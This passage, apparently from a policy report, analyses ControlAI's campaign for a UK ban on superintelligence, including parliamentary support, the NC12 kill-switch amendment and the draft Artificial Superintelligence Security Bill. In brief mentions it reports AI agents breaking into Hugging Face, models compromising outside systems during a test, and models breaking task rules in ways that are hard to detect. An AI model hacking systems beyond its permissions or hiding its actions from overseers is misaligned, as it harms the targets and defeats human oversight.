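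That promise came from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government for not keeping its promise. ControlAI wants binding regulation to include a ban on superintelligence, and anyone who believes the warning about security has a reason to want that ban. But someone who wants only compulsory safety tests could also sign in good conscience.

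Some signatories seem to want something milder. City AM reported that Viscount Camrose, who as Jonathan Berry was Britain's first AI minister, called for global rules with "tripwires" that would require developers to test very powerful models and fit them with off switches. Baroness Berger, whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign, said she would count it as success if Britain invested in its own AI and formally recognised superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". Others go further than the statement. Lord Goldsmith, for example, has asked the government to support prohibiting superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it.

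Supporters have sometimes blurred the difference between backing the campaign and endorsing a ban. In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among its proposals. Both statements were true, but together they could suggest that 100 parliamentarians had endorsed a ban.

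A letter to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, is much better evidence of support for prohibition. In the letter, dated 11 September 2026 and published by ControlAI, the signatories asked him to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed. They included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service.

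The letter came from MPs and peers, so its signatories should be compared with the 93 Westminster signatories of the statement. At most about three-quarters of those 93 can have signed both, and the true share is lower because some of the letter's signatories, such as the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, had not signed the statement. Even so, a large share of ControlAI's parliamentary supporters were willing to call for a ban once the group asked them directly.

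### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures was an impressive result. They chose eight well-known British campaigns that differed in size, method and subject, and compared how fast each had recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. Two of the eight did not count parliamentarians at all: Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The yearly rates below follow from lgonza's totals.

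| Campaign | What it counted | Total | Period | Per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signatories of its statement | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | Signatories of its statement | 93 | 16 months | 70 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers backing a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | MPs backing a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
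| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | MPs signing a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative MPs who joined | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signatories of open letters | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 |
| Results UK | Members of parliamentary groups it supports | Over 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

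lgonza considers Zero Hour the closest match, because it too is a small organisation that asks parliamentarians to back a specific position in public. ControlAI recruited about twice as fast. But all of Zero Hour's supporters are at Westminster, and if ControlAI's devolved members are left out, its lead shrinks to about one and a half times. Per member of parliamentary staff the lead disappears. ControlAI gained some 23 Westminster signatories a year for each adviser, and Zero Hour between 22 and 45. Zero Hour had help that ControlAI lacked, including more than 75,000 registered supporters and a Parliament that had already declared a climate emergency. On the other hand, a campaign's average over five years is likely to be lower than its rate in the first sixteen months, when it can approach the most sympathetic people first.

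The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI, which signed up fewer than 50 in sixteen months. It too had a large head start: a rich donor chaired it, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and polls showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This lack of early support is the best argument for lgonza's conclusion that ControlAI ranks "at or near the top" for speed. Three people raising such an unfamiliar subject with so many politicians is impressive, but the figures do not show that they did it faster or more cheaply than everybody else.

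The authors acknowledge that they are not neutral. They disclose that both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and still belong to. They took their figures for the campaign from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff, and let the organisation comment on a draft. They published the work partly so that outsiders could criticise it. Their judgement shows most in the ratings, where they describe signing ControlAI's statement as a "high" level of commitment, which seems generous for a text that asks a Labour government to do what Labour had promised.

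A count of signatures also doesn't show what the signatories believe or whether they will do anything more. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. Zero Hour has signed up 246 parliamentarians, twice ControlAI's total, but its bill had not become law by the time of the comparison. lgonza nevertheless concludes that more funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the extinction risk. Supporting that conclusion would require estimates of how likely the signatures are to lead to a law and how likely the law is to work, and neither can be derived from recruitment speed.

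### Who meets the ministers

lgonza and the co-author also looked at ControlAI's opponents, using official records from October 2024 to December 2025. They counted ministers' meetings about AI, including those at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then in charge of AI policy.

| Measure | AI industry and its allies | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meetings about AI, all departments | At least 530 | About 1 |
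| Ministerial meetings about AI at DSIT | 314, or about 5 a week | 0 |
| Organisations with recorded access to ministers | More than 50 | 1 |
| AI organisations that hired outside lobbyists | 12 | 0 |
| Staff who lobby the government | In-house teams at more than 50 organisations, plus consultants | About 3 |
| Main targets | Ministers, the prime minister, the chancellor and senior officials | Backbench MPs and peers |

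The industry had 8.7 times as many meetings with DSIT as all other organisations combined. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, while the organisations from outside the industry had 28 in total.

lgonza warns that the table does not compare like with like. Companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on ordinary parliamentarians, whose meetings do not appear in these records, so its 160 briefings are missing. The records also leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers, which would probably add to the industry's total. And ministers are supposed to meet businesses, so the number of meetings alone does not prove undue influence.

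ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan includes lobbying the executive branch, but its staff had met a minister only about once by the end of 2025. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill. Ministers' support matters because the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and a bill that ministers oppose seldom passes.

### Three debates without a vote

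On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they can question a minister but not vote on the subject. ControlAI can't claim much credit for the debate, because the MP who secured it, Iqbal Mohamed, thanked members of another campaign group, PauseAI, for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). ControlAI's staff were in the public gallery, and several of its signatories spoke. One signatory, Ben Lake, asked Britain to bring the United States and China together and seek a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. Most of the other speakers used their three minutes to talk about scams, deepfakes, copyright or chatbots that give bad medical advice.

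Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, where it might do harm. A week earlier, he had said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He also said that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, was gathering evidence.

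ControlAI's influence is much clearer in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a short debate with a speech that he said ControlAI had helped him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from building it in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Goldsmith suggested controlling the supply of advanced chips and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power stations.

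Lord Leong answered for the government that most AI should be regulated where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI has many layers, from data centres to models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. Leong's answers did not address the campaigners' main point, because a rule about how a hospital or a bank uses AI does not apply to a system that escapes from its developer before anyone has bought it.

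Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI for its support, asked in a debate what plans the government had for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He pointed to the treaty against chemical weapons and to a promise by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

Four peers accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous but doubted a moratorium:

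- Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. He wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI, and to weigh the pros and cons of legally obliging companies to open their models for testing.
- Lord Patel also thought it would not work, and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries that had already begun.
- Baroness Neville-Jones would have liked a moratorium but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president.
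- Lord Markham feared that North Korea or a terrorist group would build superintelligence in secret while the West held back.

None of the four is on ControlAI's list from that spring. Markham argued that superintelligence would be far easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. This is doubtful for now, since training the largest models takes huge data centres. He mainly objected to a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked for an international one. But ControlAI wants countries to act at home first, so his objection is relevant to its strategy.

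Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, listed Britain's work on AI testing and its role in international bodies. She did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium, and she argued that being a leader in AI would keep the country safest. The next month, Hunt wrote in a magazine article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, that an arms race would threaten even the military powers that led it, because they could lose control of their own systems.

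### The emergency shutdown amendments

In March 2026 the campaign moved from debates to legislation. Sobel and ten other MPs from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties proposed an amendment, known as NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped to draft it. NC12 would have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of any of the following:

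- large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious damage to national security
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

Miotti had suggested such a kill switch to governments in 2023, along with regular drills. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that NC12 included both. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. After a shutdown, they would need to reduce the danger and set up monitoring before restarting. The government would give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge an order in the High Court. These safeguards protect companies from a careless minister, but they could also delay a shutdown in an emergency that might last only hours.

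The amendment also required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says prominently that this could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A shutdown power is useful even to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, so the amendment gave ControlAI a way to get its main concern into a much less controversial law.

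The government did not endorse NC12, and the Commons had not considered it by early May. When the bill reached the Lords, Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. TechRadar reported in September that he wanted it only as a last resort, to halt a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure. Ministers resisted again. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government said "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

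That is true of models running abroad, which include most of those that British people use. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related complaint that British firms would still depend too much on foreign technology. The Mondaq briefing *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a kill switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it, but a government could stop an attack launched from a British data centre without such agreement. A better reason for caution is that banks and other essential services may rely on the same data centre, so shutting it down could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. NC12 partly addressed this by letting the minister switch off a single AI system.

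Peers also proposed ordinary regulation. Tarassenko, who had rejected a moratorium in January, put forward three amendments on legal powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber security. The government opposed a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

On 19 October the government proposed an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article on the opinion site UnHerd, that the amendment would also give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

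If Smith is right, this is much closer to the binding regulation that 125 politicians had backed than any earlier government offer. It is more like the compulsory testing Tarassenko raised in January than a kill switch, and it does not ban anything. ControlAI had spent almost two years telling parliamentarians that such powers were necessary, but the attack on Hugging Face in July gave ministers an obvious reason to want them regardless of the lobbying.

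### Burnham's answer

The government told the signatories of the September letter that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Burnham was more receptive to their warning. Later that month he acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", and that systems able to build better AI without human help had come much closer in recent months.

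He also said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants member countries to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027. The letter had asked him to use the presidency in much this way, but there is no direct evidence that it changed his mind, and he cited the AI Security Institute's assessment of the danger. He wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which could mean anything from a prohibition to voluntary principles. The United States is also a G20 member, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

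## What the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the emergency shutdown amendment, introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping the group write it. ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel spoke, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

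An MP can introduce a bill this way with only a title and a summary, and Parallel Parliament warns that the full text of such a bill may not be before Parliament. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May 2026 and has 42 clauses. The wording had changed at least slightly by September. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", and Stan calls the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Neither change affects the meaning. ControlAI may have made other changes, and it may have corrected some of the slips in the May draft.

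### A definition based on power over the state

The draft bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. These are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill does not compare an AI's intelligence with anyone's, whereas ControlAI's lobbying guide describes superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

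As Mondaq points out, the bill defines superintelligence by its outcomes, so nobody has to measure intelligence, which researchers don't know how to do. The definition also matches Sobel's main argument, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield.

The bill's definition of superintelligence does not require the system to act on its own. Sobel's amendment in March described AI that can "autonomously" compromise national security, but the bill leaves that word out. A hacking tool that a foreign government used to defeat British defences could therefore count as superintelligence, even if a person chose every target.

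A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that autumn shows how far this might go. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", and Associated Press reports that the government had to take some services offline. The department is part of the government, and the attack stopped it from doing some of its work. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the AI's abilities caused serious damage to national security, which would be hard for an attack on a benefits ministry. But the tool would not have to be more intelligent than a person. Restoring the word "autonomously" would exclude most such cases.

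It is also unclear whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. In British statutes, a plural generally includes the singular, so the ability to overcome a single police force might be enough. The list omits Parliament, the courts and the devolved governments.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

Most of the draft deals with precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

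A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input to superintelligence. The Home Secretary, who would hold nearly all the bill's powers, would have to list computing power from AI chips as a precursor resource and could add others. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one gets and, if known, its purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Limits on computing power and licences to train models were central to ControlAI's earlier plans, but the draft includes neither.

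The Home Secretary must also list four precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- obtaining money, credit or income with which to acquire other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or dangerous robots

An AI counts as having one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", meaning that any human involvement is a formality, consists of carrying out the AI's instructions, or is otherwise too small to give real control. The skill involving money is the broadest. An agent that can run a profitable online shop by itself might qualify, although few people would call it dangerous.

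An accelerant is a scientific or technical objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft lists one, automated AI research and development. This covers AI systems that choose hypotheses, design and train other models, produce training data or manage research projects with "material autonomy", and it also covers designing AI chips. According to Miotti, A Narrow Path would let Nvidia use AI to design chips, but the bill would allow this in Britain only if people stayed in charge of the design.

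### Intent, recklessness and precautions

The main offence is to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. A developer who deliberately trains a model to be better at hacking could therefore commit the bill's most serious crime without wanting to build a superintelligence.

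Clause 7 also rules out three defences: that the defendant meant to do good, that the work was a sideline to other research, and that the defendant was following a voluntary code. Responsible scaling policies, which ControlAI campaigned against in 2023, would count as voluntary codes.

These rules contain no exemption for safety research. Testers who train a model to attempt hacking, to find out whether it can, might be committing the offence if the training made it materially better at it. The ban also binds the Crown, so it would apply to the government's AI Security Institute and to the intelligence services, which have uses for AI that can hack. An exemption for testing under the Home Secretary's supervision would be easy to write.

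A developer can also commit the main offence through recklessness. The prosecution would have to prove that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and that the developer ignored it or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Two rules would make this easier:

- If the developer's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial.
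- If the developer also broke the official rules on precautions, and the breach was connected with that risk, the breach is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Under English criminal law, people are usually considered reckless only if they knew of the risk they were taking. Under the bill, a developer who never considered the risk could also be guilty. Gross negligence manslaughter is a precedent. Like the bill's offence, it carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and does not require the offender to have foreseen the danger. Unlike manslaughter, however, the bill's offence requires only a risk, not a death.

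The Home Secretary would write the rules on precautions, which must require developers to filter their training data to reduce material, such as hacking manuals, that teaches a precursor skill. The rules must also bar developers from rewarding a model during training for behaviour that contributes to such a skill, and require them to watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones.

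The Home Secretary would first have to give Parliament an assessment explaining which threats the precautions address, how each precaution would help and why the rules go no further than necessary. The minister would then have to review the assessment at least every six months and revise it if needed. The draft also requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk of the work.

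### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalties vary widely:

| Offence or failure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Life imprisonment for a person; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Pursuing automated AI research | The same |
| Concealing information from the government | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
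| Obstructing inspectors or disobeying an order | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Failing to take the required precautions | A fine that the Home Secretary sets |
| Failing to keep or report records on computing power | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure, with no stated maximum |

For a company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine for the most serious offences is

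10% × £10 billion = £1 billion

If the company carries on, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover:

5% × (£10 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £1.4 million

Over a year the daily fines could reach £500 million. But a start-up with no sales would face a fine of up to £18 million and no daily fine, even if investors had given it billions. The threat of life imprisonment would probably matter more to its founders than the fine. A court that convicts would also have to order the destruction of the models and other materials used in the crime, unless it needs them as evidence.

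Employees could also be liable, because anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in the prohibited work, would be treated as having committed it. To avoid liability, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had suspicions but kept working might be able to show only the first. Judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing, but not when deciding guilt.

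To encourage reporting, the draft requires the Home Secretary to set up one scheme for companies that report their own accidents and another that protects whistle-blowers, with secure anonymous channels and immunity for those who acted in good faith. The offences take effect three months after the bill becomes law, but the Home Secretary has six months to create the schemes, so a laboratory that accidentally made a dangerous discovery in between could have no safe way to report it.

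Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch. The developer could not keep a copy of the test, so it couldn't train the next model to pass. The Home Secretary could also suspend work that broke the rules and contributed to superintelligence. When a precursor skill neared a level that threatened national security, an emergency direction could stop a company even if it had broken no law. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. This power is close to the kill switch in Sobel's March amendment, except that the draft bill mentions no appeal. A company could still ask for judicial review.

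The offences cover only work in Britain, including any project that carries out a "substantial part" of its technical or organisational steps there. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could therefore be covered even if it trained its models in American data centres. A company that did all its work abroad would not be covered.

### Three cases

In the first case, a hospital uses a specialised model that looks for tumours in scans. It counts as an AI system because its developers did not specify all its behaviour in advance. It has none of the four skills and can't obstruct the army or the police, so the words "relevant human authorities" keep it outside the definition of superintelligence. Its developer would still have to follow the rules on precautions for all AI developers, but the precautions must be "proportionate", and the risk is close to zero.

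Some specialised medical models, such as those that design drugs, are harder to classify. In 2022 researchers at an American company changed their drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Whether such a model has a precursor skill depends on the word "independently". People chose the goal and changed the model, and they would have had to make the molecules themselves, so the model probably doesn't have the skill. Training an agent to plan the synthesis, order the ingredients and direct a laboratory by itself would be much riskier for its developer.

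In the second case, a company trains a general model to find flaws in software so that the owners can fix them. Defenders already want such models. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic gave selected technology companies access to Claude Mythos after claims that the model had discovered thousands of vulnerabilities, including some that people had missed for years. The list of skills includes gaining "unauthorised access" but not finding flaws, though a model that can find flaws is much closer to being able to gain that access.

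Whether the company has committed the intentional offence depends on whether it "designed" the training to make the model materially better at breaking in. The company may train the model to exploit a flaw on a test machine to prove that the flaw is real. If the model becomes materially better at breaking in as a result, the company will have trouble denying that it designed the training to do so, and its good intentions are no defence. If it trained the model only to spot and repair flaws, prosecutors would have to rely on recklessness. Even then, any material improvement in the model's ability to attack would raise the presumption of a substantial risk, and the company would have to show that it had dealt with the carry-over from repair to attack. Keeping a person in charge of the model would not help, because the bill defines a skill by what the system could do alone, even if the company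 never lets it act alone.

The bill could thus deprive British developers of a good defensive tool while criminals and developers abroad kept theirs. Its supporters can reasonably reply that similar skills let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also compromised three organisations' systems, after a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the models with internet access during a test. Anthropic had not meant to attack anyone.

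In the third case a company's models do much of its AI research, with people approving the work. The draft gives an AI "material autonomy" if it materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". The company's models influence the research, so whether they have material autonomy depends on when people approve the work. If a researcher approves each plan before the work starts, the company is within the law. If a model runs 200 experiments overnight, basing each on the last, and the researcher reviews them in the morning, the approval is too late unless the whole night counts as one "stage", a term the draft doesn't define.

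The bill doesn't define approval either. For the precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the definition of material autonomy doesn't include those words. If a manager clicked "approve" on 200 plans without reading them, that might count as approval. A court might disagree, but judges are reluctant to add conditions to a crime that carries a life sentence.

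This is less strict than A Narrow Path, which would forbid much of the work that Anthropic says Claude now leads. The bill would let Anthropic do that work in Britain if its staff approved each stage beforehand. But under the bill, an accelerant is an objective, so a company would commit an offence by trying to make those approvals unnecessary, even if it had not yet succeeded.

### What counts as a material improvement

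An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". "Meaningful" is also vague, and the definition leaves unclear what the increase is measured against. A small company that trains a mediocre model has produced a huge increase if experts compare the model with itself before training, when it could do nothing, but no increase if they compare it with the best existing models.

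Either way, almost every new frontier model would probably qualify. Developers compete to make each general model better at programming, which usually makes it better at hacking too. Nearly every such release would raise the presumption of a substantial risk, and the developer's freedom would depend on whether a jury thought a reasonable person would have gone ahead. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter's article published in LabourList months before the bill, called for regulation of "the most advanced systems" that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. The draft bill has no size threshold that would confine it to those systems.

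Experts would also need large tests to tell an improvement from luck. Suppose an old model breaks into 40 of 100 test systems and its successor into 46. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* tasks each, the standard error of the difference is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

or about 7 percentage points here. The six-point gain could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the same gain would be fairly good evidence of a real improvement, though experts would still have to decide whether six points is "meaningful". The Home Secretary could publish thresholds to guide them. Courts would treat these as evidence but not as conclusive, so a developer who stayed below one could still lose.

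### How a court could tell what a system "can" do

The bill's definition of superintelligence requires proof of what a system can do, and nobody can safely test whether an AI could overcome the armed forces. A system's capabilities also depend on what it can access. A model that is harmless on a sealed computer may be dangerous with internet access and a bank account. The draft doesn't say which of these conditions a court should consider.

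Prosecutors would have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of the precursor skills, the developer's own records and expert opinion, and this evidence may not be reliable. Mondaq describes findings by the AI Security Institute that models sometimes break the rules of a task, and that more capable models may do so in ways that are harder to detect. If a model can conceal what it is doing, a test that finds no sign of an ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

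When a developer is charged with recklessness, the prosecution can prove a risk instead of proving that the developer built a superintelligence. For the offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence, it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system is one. If it is, the police may no longer be able to arrest anyone. This offence can deter people from deploying a superintelligence but would be of little use once they had, which is a good reason for the draft to concentrate on precursors.

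### What ministers would decide

The draft leaves much of the ban to regulations. The Home Secretary would write the precautions, set the fines for ignoring them, choose which computing suppliers to monitor and design the self-reporting scheme. Both Houses would have to approve any new precursor skill or accelerant. Most other regulations, including the precautions, would become law unless either House voted against them, which very rarely happens. Because breaking the rules on precautions can be enough to prove recklessness, the Home Secretary would write part of the definition of a crime that carries a life sentence.

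There are good reasons for some of this. ControlAI's earlier plans relied on fixed computing limits, which become less effective as algorithms improve. A minister can update regulations much faster than Parliament can pass an Act. The minister would also have to explain the precautions to Parliament before making them law.

But the same freedom could weaken the ban. A skill or an accelerant has no legal effect until the Home Secretary lists it. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list those it names but sets no deadline, so a government that disliked the law could delay while campaigners went to court to speed up the process. Meanwhile, developers would be subject to the general ban on superintelligence without the parts that make it workable.

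The May text also contains plain mistakes. The penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to clause 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's duty to review them, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. The definition of material autonomy refers to itself. Judges can correct an obvious slip, but they are more cautious about doing so when somebody could go to prison.

### The duty to negotiate

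Part 5 would require the Home Secretary to seek an international ban with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. Britain would have to host or co-host a meeting of ministers in each half of the year, and the Home Secretary would report annually to Parliament on progress. The government would also have to prepare plans in case anyone, in Britain or abroad, seemed likely to build a superintelligence, and rehearse them every six months with the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

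The draft requires Britain to consult its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary decides whether to consult any other countries, including China. The Home Secretary is an odd choice to lead treaty talks, which the Foreign Office usually handles, though the Home Office runs domestic security.

A law can't make other countries agree, even if it requires a minister to negotiate with them. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

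### The government's refusal

The government turned the bill down on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the next day that no country could tackle the risks of AI alone and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). In a written answer of 28 September, Lord Wood repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

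The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, gave him a strong reply to that last argument. Its report that month, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, found that regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that posed unacceptable risks, and that developers worked with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. The committee wanted a single AI regulator and a law with stricter duties for riskier systems. Such a law would be easier for the government to accept than Sobel's bill and would fill the same gap in regulators' powers, but it would not necessarily forbid superintelligence.

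*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, refused to legislate, telling the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

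John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, it will probably face a civil claim from the owners rather than prosecution. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest test so far, the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

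The lawyers are right that copyright is a poor substitute for the bill. Copyright makes training expensive, but a rich company can pay, and it doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot. Narayan's point about data centres is better, at least for now. But if nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose little by banning it, which helps ControlAI's case for a ban as a first step towards an agreement. The burden would come from the rules on precursors, which would affect models that British companies can build.

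The Commons listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq both expected it to fail without government support. On Fridays, MPs usually spend most of their time on a few priority bills, and a single objection can block a bill they reach too late to debate. It is unclear whether they reached Sobel's bill.

The government chose a different course. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the prime minister proposed four safeguards to MPs on 30 November: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent experts to assess how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. None of the four safeguards would prohibit any kind of AI. Unless the government changes its mind,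 Sobel's bill will lapse when the parliamentary session ends, and Mondaq does not expect the next session to begin before late 2027.

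## The campaign in North America and the case for an international ban

A British ban would not apply to most of the companies closest to building superintelligence, because they are American. ControlAI has lobbied in Washington since mid-2025 and has also started a smaller campaign in Canada.

### Briefings in Washington and Ottawa

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an appeal to large donors by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports that ControlAI met 18 members of Congress in five months and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI had one employee doing this work for most of that time. ControlAI says its American supporters have also used its online tool to send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

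With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, and they could in principle meet every member within three to six months. At the rate achieved so far it would take longer:

18 advocates × 18 members ÷ 5 months ≈ 65 members a month

Congress has 535 voting members, so they would need just over eight months, but the first politicians to accept a meeting are probably the easiest to get. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum version of the appeal, asked how well the third, fourth and fifth recruits would do. The thread also includes the worry that raising awareness can backfire, since warnings about AI led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that learns how powerful superintelligence might be could decide to build it first.

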